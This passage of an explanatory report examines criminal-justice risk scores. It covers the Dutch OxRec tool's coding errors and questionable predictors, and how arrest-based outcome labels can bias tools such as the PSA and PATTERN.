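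The tool also stays calibrated only while the share of wrong files stays the same. If a county adopts it and half of the county's five-prior files are wrong, police will rearrest 50 percent of that group, and the tool will overestimate their risk. Correcting records can also throw off a tool's calibration. If a tool counts priors from the state file, adding the roughly 380,000 convictions that Los Angeles failed to send to the state will raise the score of anyone whose old conviction now appears. Those people's earlier scores were probably too low, but the new ones will be accurate only if someone re-estimates the weights from the fuller records.

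A risk score depends on more than records. Someone also has to define each predictor, estimate the weights on some group of people, and code the formula. One tool in the Netherlands had faults in all three steps.

### The Dutch OxRec

Three organizations provide probation services in the Netherlands. One of their main tasks is to advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, for example on whether to require treatment or ban someone from an area. From 2018, their staff had to complete the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) each time they gave advice. In 2023 and 2024, they used it more than 43,500 times a year.

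On February 12, 2026, the Dutch inspectorate for justice and security (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), the report of a ten-month investigation. Inspectors examined the tool's code, the studies behind it and the training material, and interviewed staff.

OxRec uses 13 facts about a person: sex, age, time in detention, whether the current conviction is for violence, any earlier violent conviction, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighborhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse, and psychological problems. Each answer adds to or subtracts from a total. In the version for violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. A formula converts the total into the probability that the person will reoffend within one year and within two, both for any offense and for a violent one. For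 any offense, a two-year probability below 30 percent counts as low, 30 to 49 percent as medium, and 50 percent or more as high. For violence, the medium band starts at 10 percent and the high band at 30 percent.

### Mistakes in the code

The inspectors found three mistakes in the software, all there since 2018. The most damaging was that the programmers had swapped OxRec's two formulas, one for prisoners and one for everyone else. As a result, prisoners got scores that were too low, and people outside prison got scores that were too high.

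The programmers had also set the software to treat anyone detained for less than six months as a non-prisoner. By luck this did no harm, because the swap made the software apply the prisoners' formula to "non-prisoners", and that was the right formula for these short-term prisoners. Correcting the swap alone would have given them the wrong formula for the first time.

The remaining mistake was in the weight for drug misuse in the prediction of general reoffending, which was 0.512 instead of 0.571. OxRec is a Cox model, a statistical method for estimating how quickly an event happens. In such a model, the correct weight multiplies a drug user's rate of reoffending by about 1.77, while the wrong one multiplies it by about 1.67. On its own, this error would lower a 40 percent risk to about 38 percent, so it mattered far less than the swap.

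The developers had published their formulas and weights, so anyone could have found the swap by recalculating one long-term prisoner's score by hand and comparing it with the software's result. The inspectors concluded that the service had too few software tests to catch the error. They also found that no single person or committee was responsible for the tools, and that the expertise to maintain them was spread across the three organizations.

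In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis objected that a company kept the formula behind his score secret. OxRec's formula was public, and its results went to the suspect as well as to the prosecutor and judge, according to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The swap still lasted seven years. Publishing a formula lets outsiders criticize it, but here the published formula was correct and the program was not, so only someone who compared the two could have found the fault. Probation officers could not easily do so because their software did not show them the weights.

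### Swedish weights for Dutch clients

Even without the coding mistakes, the tool was a poor fit. Researchers at Oxford University built it in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service used it for prisoners, but also for convicted people outside prison and for suspects who had not been convicted.

Before adopting OxRec, the service asked the tool's developers to validate it on data from 2011 and 2012 covering 15,401 Dutch people. The AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. The inspectors rated 0.68 as "limited", while APPR called the same figure "good" for the PSA, so the number is more informative than either label.

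One likely reason for the drop is that the questions had changed meaning. For 11 of the 13 facts, the Dutch definition differed from the one used to set the Swedish weights. In the Swedish data, a person counted as employed if he had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. The weight for employment came from people with paid jobs and may not suit a full-time parent. The developers wrote that the different definitions, and differences between the two populations, may have contributed to the weaker result.

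The validation also showed that OxRec greatly overestimated how often Dutch people reoffended. The developers corrected this by lowering everyone's prediction by the same factor until the average matched the observed rate. They left the relative weights unchanged. Those weights were still based on Swedish prisoners, who used fewer drugs than the Dutch clients and had committed fewer violent offenses, but reoffended more.

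The Dutch version left out two factors that the Swedish model used. The service left out migration background because using it would have meant treating people differently by ethnicity, which the constitution forbids. The software instead gave every client 30.75 percent of the weight that a migrant would have received, because 30.75 percent of the Swedish prisoners had been migrants. The service also left out severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the validation data did not include it, and the software assumed that no client was severely mentally ill.

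Filling a gap with an average is normal when estimating the risk of a whole population, because the errors for migrants and non-migrants roughly cancel out. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid objected to using it on individuals, for whom the errors do not cancel out. Everyone either has a migration background or does not, so assigning 30.75 percent of the weight is wrong for each person. A person with psychosis got a score that was too low, and the officer had no box to tick that would raise it. Developers who drop a fact can avoid these errors by re-estimating all the other weights without it, because the weights depend on one another. The service could have done this with the data it had collected since 2018, but it did not.

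The validation was therefore less reassuring than it seemed. The developers tested their own formula on research data before the service put its software into use, and the service never repeated the test. The AUC of 0.68 applies to a version that officers did not have, and nobody measured how well the swapped version predicted.

### What the 21 percent counts

To estimate the effect of the faults, the inspectors simulated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each one once as the developers had intended and once as the service's software did it. The two probabilities never matched exactly, but for most combinations they fell in the same risk category.

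| Category from the service's software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the software underestimated the risk in 75 percent of the combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average. Where it overestimated, the average error was 6.2 points. Some errors in each direction were larger than 15 points. The errors for violent reoffending averaged a point or less, because OxRec's formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners differ less for that outcome.

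These percentages are shares of combinations, not of people. Each combination counts once, whether it describes hundreds of real clients or none. Half of the combinations describe women, and as many have a high income as have no income, whatever the proportions among people on probation. The simulation therefore can't show how many people a year got the wrong category. The true number could be well above or below the roughly 9,000 that comes from multiplying 21 percent by 43,500.

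It is uncertain whether most real errors made scores too low. OxRec has four bands for time in detention, and three of them are for six months or longer, so long-term prisoners probably make up a much larger share of the list of combinations than of the service's caseload. The swap lowered their scores and raised those of people outside prison. If most clients were outside prison, more of the real errors may have made scores too high. An estimate for actual clients would require the answers that officers entered.

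The comparison also treats the developers' intended result as correct, although that result is a prediction with limited accuracy. The intended result includes migration background, so part of the 21 percent comes from the service's deliberate decision not to score people by ethnicity. That decision was defensible but the way the service carried it out was not, and the simulation does not separate their effects.

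The accompanying press notice, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), gave the public a simpler figure. It said that the service had assessed the risk wrongly in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", but did not explain the calculation. The inspectorate most likely counted a combination as wrong if the category for either general or violent reoffending was wrong. That would put the share between 21 percent, if the violent errors all occurred alongside general ones, and 27 percent, if none did. Whatever the calculation, the figure was a share of hypothetical answers, but "recommendations" makes it sound like a share of advice about real people. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) then reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", which sounds like a rate of failed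 predictions, although no one had compared the software's predictions with what clients went on to do.

### The coin toss

The service mainly defends OxRec by saying that it never decided anything. Officers first study nine areas of a client's life, such as housing, money, addiction and attitude, and the service describes the score as a "mirror" for checking their own conclusions. Officers who disagree with the score may depart from it if they give reasons.

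An internal training podcast told officers not to disregard OxRec, because their own judgment was as reliable as a coin toss. For cases where the tool rates someone low risk but the officer thinks medium, a speaker suggested checking whether the percentage was only a point or two short of the medium band and adjusting the professional judgment accordingly.

OxRec had an AUC of 0.68 in its validation, against 0.5 for a coin toss, but that was with the formulas in the right places, and the officers were using a version in which they had been swapped. The inspectorate said in its press notice that the comparison overstated the tool's reliability. The comparison also weakened the only safeguard that might have caught the swap, the officers' own judgment. Officers who met long-term prisoners and repeatedly thought the scores too low would have been right, but the podcast gave them a reason to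 doubt themselves.

It is harder to establish how far officers followed the score. In 2023 and 2024 their final judgment matched OxRec's category in 78 percent of cases. Some of that agreement would have occurred without the tool, since officers consider criminal history, drugs and work too, but the inspectors could not tell how much. But the software's design encouraged agreement. Officers filled in OxRec last, and the program asked for their final judgment as soon as the result appeared. The inspectors saw a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

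Five officers said in interviews that the score counted as much as their own estimate, reduced the thinking and explaining they had to do, and sometimes settled doubtful cases. Some added that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score. Five people can't represent the whole service, but a larger 2021 analysis by researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam also found that the score influenced officers. The OxRec score and the client's criminal history had the most influence on their final judgments of general risk, and OxRec had the most influence on their judgments of violence risk. The researchers still concluded that the tool was not decisive.

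The scores also reached the courts. The inspectors found 97 published judgments that mention OxRec, though only some Dutch judgments are published. All 97 referred to general reoffending, the prediction with the largest errors in the simulation.

### Neighborhood and income

Critics regard two of the 13 facts as stand-ins for ethnicity. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, argued in a Dutch law journal that the neighborhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighborhoods have many residents with a migration background. The service answered that the Dutch version included no question about ethnicity. The minister responsible told parliament that the score selected people by socioeconomic status and not by race or origin. Neither addressed Van Dijck's point that a fact can sort people by ethnicity even if it isn't about ethnicity.

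The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, has published rules for risk profiling that class both neighborhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An agency may use them only if they make the tool substantially better, no reasonable alternative exists, the agency monitors quality continuously, and the benefits outweigh the harm to individuals and society. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid concluded that the service could not demonstrate that it had met any of these conditions, and that its current use of neighborhood and income was prohibited.

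The service had already weakened its own case for using neighborhood. It had told Van Dijck that the neighborhood score had a "minimal impact", changing a client's probability by 0 to 2 percentage points on average. The service meant this as reassurance, but a factor that barely changes the prediction can hardly make it substantially better. The effect of removing income is unknown, because nobody has compared OxRec with and without it.

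There is also a serious argument for using neighborhood and income. The service's director, Jessica Westerik, told the television program Nieuwsuur that there had been enough scientific evidence at the time to consider both relevant. In written answers to a member of parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), the state secretary for justice agreed that both correlate with reoffending and that ignoring such facts could make estimates less realistic, and would have the service remove them only if they caused an unjustified distinction between groups. But a fact can predict well and still be an unlawful basis for treating people differently, which is why the service removed migration background even though it also raised the predicted risk in the Swedish model.

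The planned repair could make this problem worse. The inspectors want the service to re-estimate the weights from recent Dutch data, which should make individual scores more accurate. If migration background predicts rearrest or reconviction in those data and the model cannot use it, the weights of related facts, likely including neighborhood and income, will tend to absorb part of its effect. A retrained OxRec could therefore fit Dutch clients better but also sort them more strongly by origin, unless the service tests for this or drops neighborhood and income.

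### The pause

The inspectors gave the boards of the three organizations their preliminary findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until February 12, 2026, the day the inspectorate published its findings. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), the state secretary said the service had not stopped earlier because so many employees depended on the tool that it needed time to agree on new ways of working. The inspectors thought it logical to suspend the tool if it could not be repaired quickly, but the service had also told them that a halt would badly disrupt its work. If the tool only supported professional judgment, it should have been easier to stop using.

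The service accepted all of the inspectors' recommendations. During the pause, officers still assess the risk of reoffending, and a second officer or a group of colleagues reviews the advice in place of the score. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament, describes these arrangements and promises a complete check of the software before OxRec returns. The ministry wants it back because it says responsible use makes advice more efficient and consistent. The letter mentions other adjustments to the software besides the swap but doesn't list them, so it is unclear whether the service also corrected the six-month rule that the swap had made harmless.

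Three other tools, the STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, stayed in use. Officers complete them for men suspected or convicted of sexual offenses. The inspectors found no coding mistakes in any of them, but their accuracy for current Dutch clients is unknown. Researchers had tested only the STATIC-99R in the Netherlands, on men from 1995 to 2002, and had not checked its calibration. The labels can also mislead, because a 20 percent risk of a new sexual offense counts as "high" on the STATIC-99R, while a 20 percent risk of any new offense counts as "low" on OxRec. For the sexual offense tools, officers see only the label and the points, not a percentage. Their final judgment matched the label in 82 percent of cases.

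No one knows whether the faults in OxRec kept anyone in jail or released anyone too soon. The inspectors did not study how they affected advice or sentences. The internal note *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) acknowledges that probation advice influences decisions about pretrial detention and punishment. Westerik told Nieuwsuur that she could not rule out early releases or longer sentences, but thought the likelihood "very low". When a member of parliament asked whether the government knew of anyone who had demonstrably received a heavier punishment because of the algorithms, the state secretary answered no. That answer is weak evidence that no one did, because nobody had looked. The government says nobody can, because advice always rests on a human judgment that no one can reconstruct years later.

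That is true of what an officer was thinking, but much of the rest can be recovered. The inspectors noted that the service had collected data since 2018 that it could have used for retraining. It could use the same data to run the correct formula on past clients and count how many had been placed in too high or too low a category. It could then check whether officers agreed with the wrong categories about as often as with the right ones. If they did, the scores had probably influenced them. If officers usually overrode the wrong categories, Westerik's confidence would have some support. Such a review would miss the clients with severe mental illness, whose condition OxRec never recorded, but it would replace a simulation of 2.9 million hypothetical people with a count of real clients.

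The ministry promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. In OxRec's Algorithm Register entry, dated four days after the pause, the tool's status is "in development" and the service reports that it is repeating the Dutch validation.

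## Do arrest records measure crime?

With enough money and patience, officials can correct mistakes like the swapped formulas in OxRec and the unsent outcomes in Los Angeles. But even a perfectly kept arrest record would list only the offenses that someone noticed, that police wrote down, and that led to the person's arrest. Most offenses are lost at one of those steps, which matters for risk scores if they are lost more often for some people than for others.

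### From offense to arrest

*The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) compares the Justice Department's two ways of counting crime. The National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of households about crimes they have experienced, including those they did not report to the police. The FBI collects data on incidents recorded by police departments.

*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that, according to survey data, people told the police about 47.9 percent of violent victimizations and 30.5 percent of property victimizations in 2024. The share depends heavily on the offense. Police heard about 75 percent of motor vehicle thefts but only 25 percent of other household thefts, so someone who steals a car is more likely to be reported than someone who steals a bicycle. Some victims who didn't go to the police feared reprisal, some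 thought the police could not or would not do anything, and some considered the matter private or trivial.

Most reported crimes then go unsolved. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared 47.4 percent of reported violent crimes and 17.4 percent of reported property crimes that year. A crime counts as cleared when police arrest someone for it, or identify the offender but cannot make an arrest, for example because the offender has died.

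Multiplying the share of crimes reported to police by the share of reported crimes that police clear gives an estimate of how many offenses are solved. The FBI's violent crime total leaves out simple assault (assault without a weapon or serious injury), so the comparable reporting rate from the survey is 60.2 percent. By this method, police clear about 29 percent of serious violent crimes and 5 percent of property crimes. The estimates are approximate because the data come from different years and the survey covers households but not shops.

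Neither figure includes drug use, drug dealing or drunk driving, which usually have no victim to call the police. Officers find these offenses by looking for them, so the number of arrests depends on where they look.

A risk tool can be useful even if few offenses lead to arrest. If every offense had the same one-in-twenty chance of arrest, police would still arrest frequent offenders more often than occasional ones. The tool would rank people in roughly the right order, although its percentages would greatly underestimate offending. The ranking goes wrong when the chance of arrest differs between groups, which is the label bias described earlier.

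### Two districts with the same amount of crime

In an invented example, courts release 1,000 people in each of two districts, Hillside and Riverside. In each district, 300 of them, or 30 percent, commit one new offense. Police make an arrest for 20 percent of these offenses in Hillside and 40 percent in Riverside, which has more patrols. Hillside therefore has 60 rearrests and Riverside 120, which gives rearrest rates of 6 and 12 percent even though the same share of people reoffended in both.

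A tool trained on rearrest, with district as a predictor, will rate people from Riverside as twice as risky as people from Hillside. If the court sets the cutoff for high risk at 10 percent, it will label everyone from Riverside high risk and nobody from Hillside, although the two groups are equally likely to offend.

Validation would miss this, as it misses errors in the files, because the tool would be perfectly calibrated for rearrest as long as policing stayed the same. Its AUC for rearrest would be 0.59, within the range APPR reports for the PSA, but its AUC for offending would be 0.5.

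Reviewing the field in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that validation studies often pay too little attention to how the recorded outcomes came about. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that this matters for policy. People often object that making a tool fairer makes it less accurate, but if accuracy is measured by agreement with rearrest data, some of the lost accuracy may only be lost agreement with policing patterns.

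Removing the district from the tool only partly solves the problem. People in Riverside would still be charged and convicted more often than people in Hillside who behave the same way, and the PSA counts pending charges and convictions.

There is evidence that real places differ like this. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites two studies that measured conduct separately from enforcement. In Seattle, Beckett and colleagues used surveys and field observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people than for White people doing the same thing. Cai and colleagues estimated speeding from mobile phone movements, and found that the number of tickets differed between neighborhoods even after accounting for how much people sped.

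### Why extra information can make a tool worse

Statisticians often give a model every predictor they have, assuming that useless ones do no harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call this the "kitchen sink" approach and prove that it can fail when the outcome label is a proxy. Adding a predictor such as neighborhood can improve the prediction of rearrest but worsen the prediction of offending.

Two more invented defendants, one from Hillside and one from Riverside, help explain why. Each was arrested twice last year. Suppose people in both districts commit five offenses a year on average, with wide variation from person to person. The average in Riverside is two arrests, so the Riverside man is probably an average offender. The average in Hillside is one, so the Hillside man probably offends more than most of his neighbors, though part of his record may be bad luck.

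| | Hillside man | Riverside man |
|---|---|---|
| Share of offenses that lead to arrest | 20% | 40% |
| Average arrests per person in his district | 1 | 2 |
| His arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated offenses per year | 6.7 | 5 |
| Expected arrests next year | 1.3 | 2 |

(The estimates assume that offending rates follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 3.5, and that each man's rate stays the same.)

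A model that includes neighborhood will give the Riverside man the higher score. He is more likely to be arrested, but the score will be wrong about offenses because he probably commits fewer than the other man. A model without neighborhood gives the two men the same score, which is also wrong but doesn't put them in the wrong order.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that leaving a predictor Z out of a model gives better predictions of offending, Y, measured by average squared error, if Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs. Here Y′ is rearrest and X is the model's other predictors. For example, Z might be whether someone comes from a heavily policed area. The condition then holds if, among people who are the same on every other predictor, those from heavily policed areas are more likely to be rearrested but less likely to offend. The result applies to models whose predictions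 rise or fall in a straight line with Z.

That pattern is likely when neighborhood has little effect on how much people offend, and when neighborhood and offending both directly affect another predictor, such as the number of past arrests. In the table, Hillside and Riverside have the same average offending, and each man's record depends on both policing and his conduct. The argument fails if people in heavily policed areas actually offend much more, and the model should then include neighborhood. It also fails if arrest differs from offending only by random noise unrelated to any predictor, in which case the proof shows that more information helps.

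The condition guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. A predictor with a weak positive link to offending and a strong positive link to arrest can still make predictions worse, because the model bases the predictor's weight on its link to arrest.

No one knows how often this happens in real courts. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and past arrests, and the other added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The researchers had real data on rearrests but had to simulate offending. The smaller model predicted offending better when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas offended less than others with the same age and past arrests. The larger model did better when they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more. The researchers could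 not tell from the data which assumption was right.

Their other test comes from medicine, where the true outcome is easier to observe. Hospitals use predictions of future spending to choose patients for extra care, although spending is only a proxy for need. A model with 128 predictors found more of the patients who turned out to have several chronic diseases than a model with 150 that also included past spending and demographics. The data were a synthetic copy of real patient records, made to protect privacy. Of the two tests, this one is better evidence that the effect is more than a mathematical possibility, though it comes from outside criminal justice.

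Courts can calculate how neighborhood relates to rearrest but not to offending. The Dutch state secretary defended the use of neighborhood and income in OxRec because both correlate with reoffending. If that means recorded reoffending, the correlation does not show whether they belong in the tool. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) also uses the example of neighborhood and arrests, and proposes a statistical model meant to reduce disparities in predictions. Any such model still needs assumptions about offending, because only arrests and neighborhood are observable.

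### Records made by unlawful policing

The police in the examples so far acted lawfully but patrolled unevenly. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, by Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford (2019), examines what happens when police act unlawfully. Predictive policing tools forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. The paper identifies 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed these tools while under investigation or court-supervised reform for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

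The evidence linking police misconduct to predictive tools varied by jurisdiction. In Chicago, the researchers documented that records from the period of misconduct went directly into the city's predictive system. In New Orleans, they used extensive evidence of unlawful policing, along with litigation, to infer a very high risk that such records had fed a predictive system or could do so. In Maricopa County, Arizona, they also found extensive evidence of unlawful policing, but the authorities had disclosed too little about their predictive systems for the researchers to assess the risk.

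Even in Chicago, the fact that tainted records went into a system does not show how much they changed its forecasts. None of these cases involves a score that a judge used for bail or sentencing. It is reasonable to expect unlawful arrests to affect those scores too, because they go into the same criminal histories as lawful ones, but these cases do not show that they do. A tool that counts only convictions would ignore an unlawful arrest if a court threw out the charge, while a tool that counts pending charges would add points until the court did so.

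Police can also distort the figures by how they classify an incident. The FBI counts aggravated assault as a violent crime but not simple assault, so a department that records aggravated assaults as simple ones reports less violent crime than occurred. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, note that the FBI's incident data do not track reports that police decided were unfounded. Researchers who rely on those data cannot check whether the police were right.

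### Are arrests for violence more reliable?

Supporters of risk tools reasonably argue that a tool that predicts arrest for violence should have less label bias than one that predicts any arrest. Police have wide discretion over drug and traffic offenses but much less over a stabbing, and a violent crime usually has a victim who can describe the attacker.

Beck (2021) reported in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* that Black people made up 33 percent of those arrested for nonfatal violent crimes in 2018 but 13 percent of the population. Fogliato and colleagues cite several comparisons in which the racial mix of violent offenders that victims described roughly matched the mix among people arrested, which suggests that biased arrests don't explain the whole gap. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits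 crimes. That is fair for drug offenses, but victims' accounts are a partial exception for violence.

Figures that match nationally can still hide large differences. Fogliato and colleagues calculated how often an arrest followed in about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and each of them was Black or White.

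| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, police arrested White offenders at a higher rate than Black offenders, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. Most of the difference came from where the offenses occurred. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, they made an arrest in 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for half of all Tennessee incidents with a Black offender and only 5 percent of those with a White offender, which produced a 20-point gap in arrest rates statewide.

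The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that people in neighborhoods with a history of police misconduct may be less willing to help investigators. The data contain too little about cooperation to decide between these explanations. When the researchers controlled for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of race depended on which sample of crimes they used, so they drew no causal conclusion.

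Someone who commits an assault in Nashville is about twice as likely to be recorded as a "violent rearrest" as someone who does the same in Memphis. A risk score trained on those arrests would tend to understate the danger from people in Memphis, where most recorded offenders are Black. Label bias can therefore make a group look safer than it is, as well as more dangerous. The victims harmed by such an underestimate are mostly Black too, since most violent crime takes place between people of the same race.

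How well arrests measure crime also varies by offense. Police made an arrest in only about a quarter of the rapes they knew of, and many victims never report, so Fogliato and colleagues warn that a tool trained on arrests could severely underestimate reoffending by sex offenders.

Restricting the label to violence also leaves few events for developing a tool, because violent rearrests are rare. A judge cannot use the resulting tool to assess the risk of burglary or car theft.

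### Would convictions be a better label?

Developers can also train tools on reconviction. A conviction requires a guilty plea or a finding of guilt by a judge or jury, so this label excludes many arrests that police should never have made. If Riverside officers also arrested 30 innocent people and the court dismissed every case, the district's rearrest rate would rise from 12 to 15 percent, but its reconviction rate would not change.

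Reconviction rates also leave out offenses that never led to an arrest. If courts convict half of the people whom police rightly arrest in each district, the reconviction rates are 3 percent in Hillside and 6 percent in Riverside, so Riverside still looks twice as risky.

Conviction labels also reflect the decisions of prosecutors and courts. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, expect the step from arrest to conviction to add racial disparities. Convictions are rarer than arrests and come later, so developers have less data and must wait for it. Conviction data also depends on courts reporting outcomes, so in a state with reporting gaps like Kentucky's, many convicted people could appear in the training data as not having reoffended. Choosing between arrests and convictions as the label is partly a value judgment,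 because their errors affect different people.

### Checking the tools against surveys

If police records cannot show how much people offend, researchers can survey the public. Victim surveys cover violence and theft, and anonymous self-report surveys cover people's own drug offenses and drunk driving.

Zilka and colleagues used both kinds to test four scoring scales, including two of the PSA's, on a random sample of 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas. They first compared Black and White people of the same sex and similar age and arrest record, and found small differences in scores. Then they estimated each group's unrecorded offending. For example, if a group has 40 arrests for an offense and surveys suggest that 5 percent of such offenses lead to arrest, the group committed about 800. They assigned the unrecorded offenses at random to the group's members, giving more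 to people with more arrests for that offense, and compared Black and White people again, this time with similar totals of offenses.

| Scale | Black–White gap, similar arrests | Black–White gap, similar estimated offenses |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| OGRS3, used in England and Wales | 0.5 | 4.5 |

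The gaps are in percentage points of each scale's full range, and Black people scored higher in every case. On the PSA's six-category scale for new arrests, 7.1 points is about a third of a category. That is a modest shift for one person but could move many people across a cut point. The gap arises because, in the survey data, Black men were more likely than White men to be arrested for the same drug and drunk-driving offenses. Zilka and colleagues suggest that these offenses are probably why the general scale moved more than the violent one.

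The result is a simulation built on estimates. The researchers applied national arrest rates to one Texas county, and nobody knows how unrecorded offenses are distributed among people with arrest records. The gap between Black and White scores remained when they varied their assumptions, but the results for Hispanic people were not robust, partly because the victim survey had too few cases to estimate their arrest rates separately. Self-report surveys also miss people in prison and many of the poorest, and some respondents lie.

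Victim surveys are less reliable than their official status suggests. Between 2023 and 2024, the estimated share of robberies reported to police rose from 42 to 73 percent, while the share of rapes and sexual assaults fell from 46 to 24 percent, according to Tapp and Coen. Small numbers probably explain much of these changes, especially as only half of the usual sample answered the old questionnaire in 2024, while the other half answered a redesigned one. The old version produced an estimate of 6.7 million violent victimizations for the year and the new one 8.2 million, according to *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026). The Bureau of Justice Statistics warns against comparing the two series, and the gap shows how much the estimate depends on how interviewers ask the questions. In 2025, only 53 percent of eligible households took part, and a lapse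 in government funding stopped interviews for two months.

Surveys have a more basic limit: they describe groups, so they can show that a tool treats two groups differently for the same conduct but can't supply the outcome label for a particular defendant. Medical records describe victims without naming offenders. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites work that combined police, hospital and ambulance data to locate lasting hot spots of violence. Those locations help a commander decide where to send patrols, but they don't help a judge decide whom to release.

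Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that when the true outcome is too expensive to collect for everyone, researchers could measure it for a smaller group and use that group to test which predictors help. For courts, this would mean confidentially interviewing a sample of released defendants about any crimes they had committed since release, then matching their answers to their risk scores. The interviews would cost far less than a national survey, but the defendants would have open cases and strong reasons not to admit to crimes.

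## Which value judgements are built into a risk tool?

Even with complete records, flawless software and a way to observe every offense, a state would have to decide which offenses its risk tool should predict, which facts about a person it may use, and how much risk is too much. These are value judgements, which evidence can inform but not settle. Agencies still often call the resulting tools objective. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), a policy for prison staff, states that the Bureau's risk tool "objectively assesses" how likely a prisoner is to reoffend.

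In *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, law professor Jessica Eaglin (2017) divides the making of sentencing risk tools into two stages. Developers first choose the data, define recidivism, select predictors and fit a model. They then turn the model's output into categories such as "low" and "high", which means deciding who counts as a risk and how much risk society should tolerate. She argues that they usually do this without guidance from lawmakers and have an incentive to use whatever data are cheap and easy to get.

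The Bureau's tool is a good place to examine these choices because the government publishes its points and results. Congress ordered the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN) in the First Step Act of 2018. The Act lets eligible prisoners earn credits that can move them sooner to supervised release, home confinement or a halfway house, and their PATTERN category affects how fast they earn the credits. The latest detailed test is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Its researchers scored 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019 and followed them for three years. PATTERN was not yet in use when these people left, so the researchers reconstructed their scores from prison files, and the scores cannot have influenced the releases.

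### What counts as failure, and for how long

PATTERN predicts general and violent recidivism. "General recidivism" means any new arrest within three years of release, except for traffic offenses other than drunk driving, or any return to federal prison. "Violent recidivism" means a new arrest for a violent offense, and the Bureau counts weapons offenses as violent. To count as lower risk, a prisoner must score minimum or low on both scales.

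Officials could have decided that only the risk of violence matters. In the 2019 group, 2,445 men (7 percent) and 625 women (12 percent) scored in the lower half for violence but in the higher half for general recidivism. A violence-only rule would have put all of them in the lower-risk group. No study can show whether that would be right, because it depends on whether the chance of a drug or theft arrest justifies keeping someone in prison longer.

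The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to the general definition in a statement in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* (2022). It wanted the tool to predict only convictions for new crimes. The present definition also counts people who return to prison for technical violations (breaches of their release conditions). The ACLU reported that the Justice Department had refused to change the definition in 2020, partly because it lacked conviction data and partly because other federal agencies define recidivism in a similar way. These are reasons of convenience, which fits Eaglin's account of developers' incentives. In 2023 the Bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a reconviction measure. Yet *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the Government Accountability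 Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, still describes the outcome as any arrest or return to custody.

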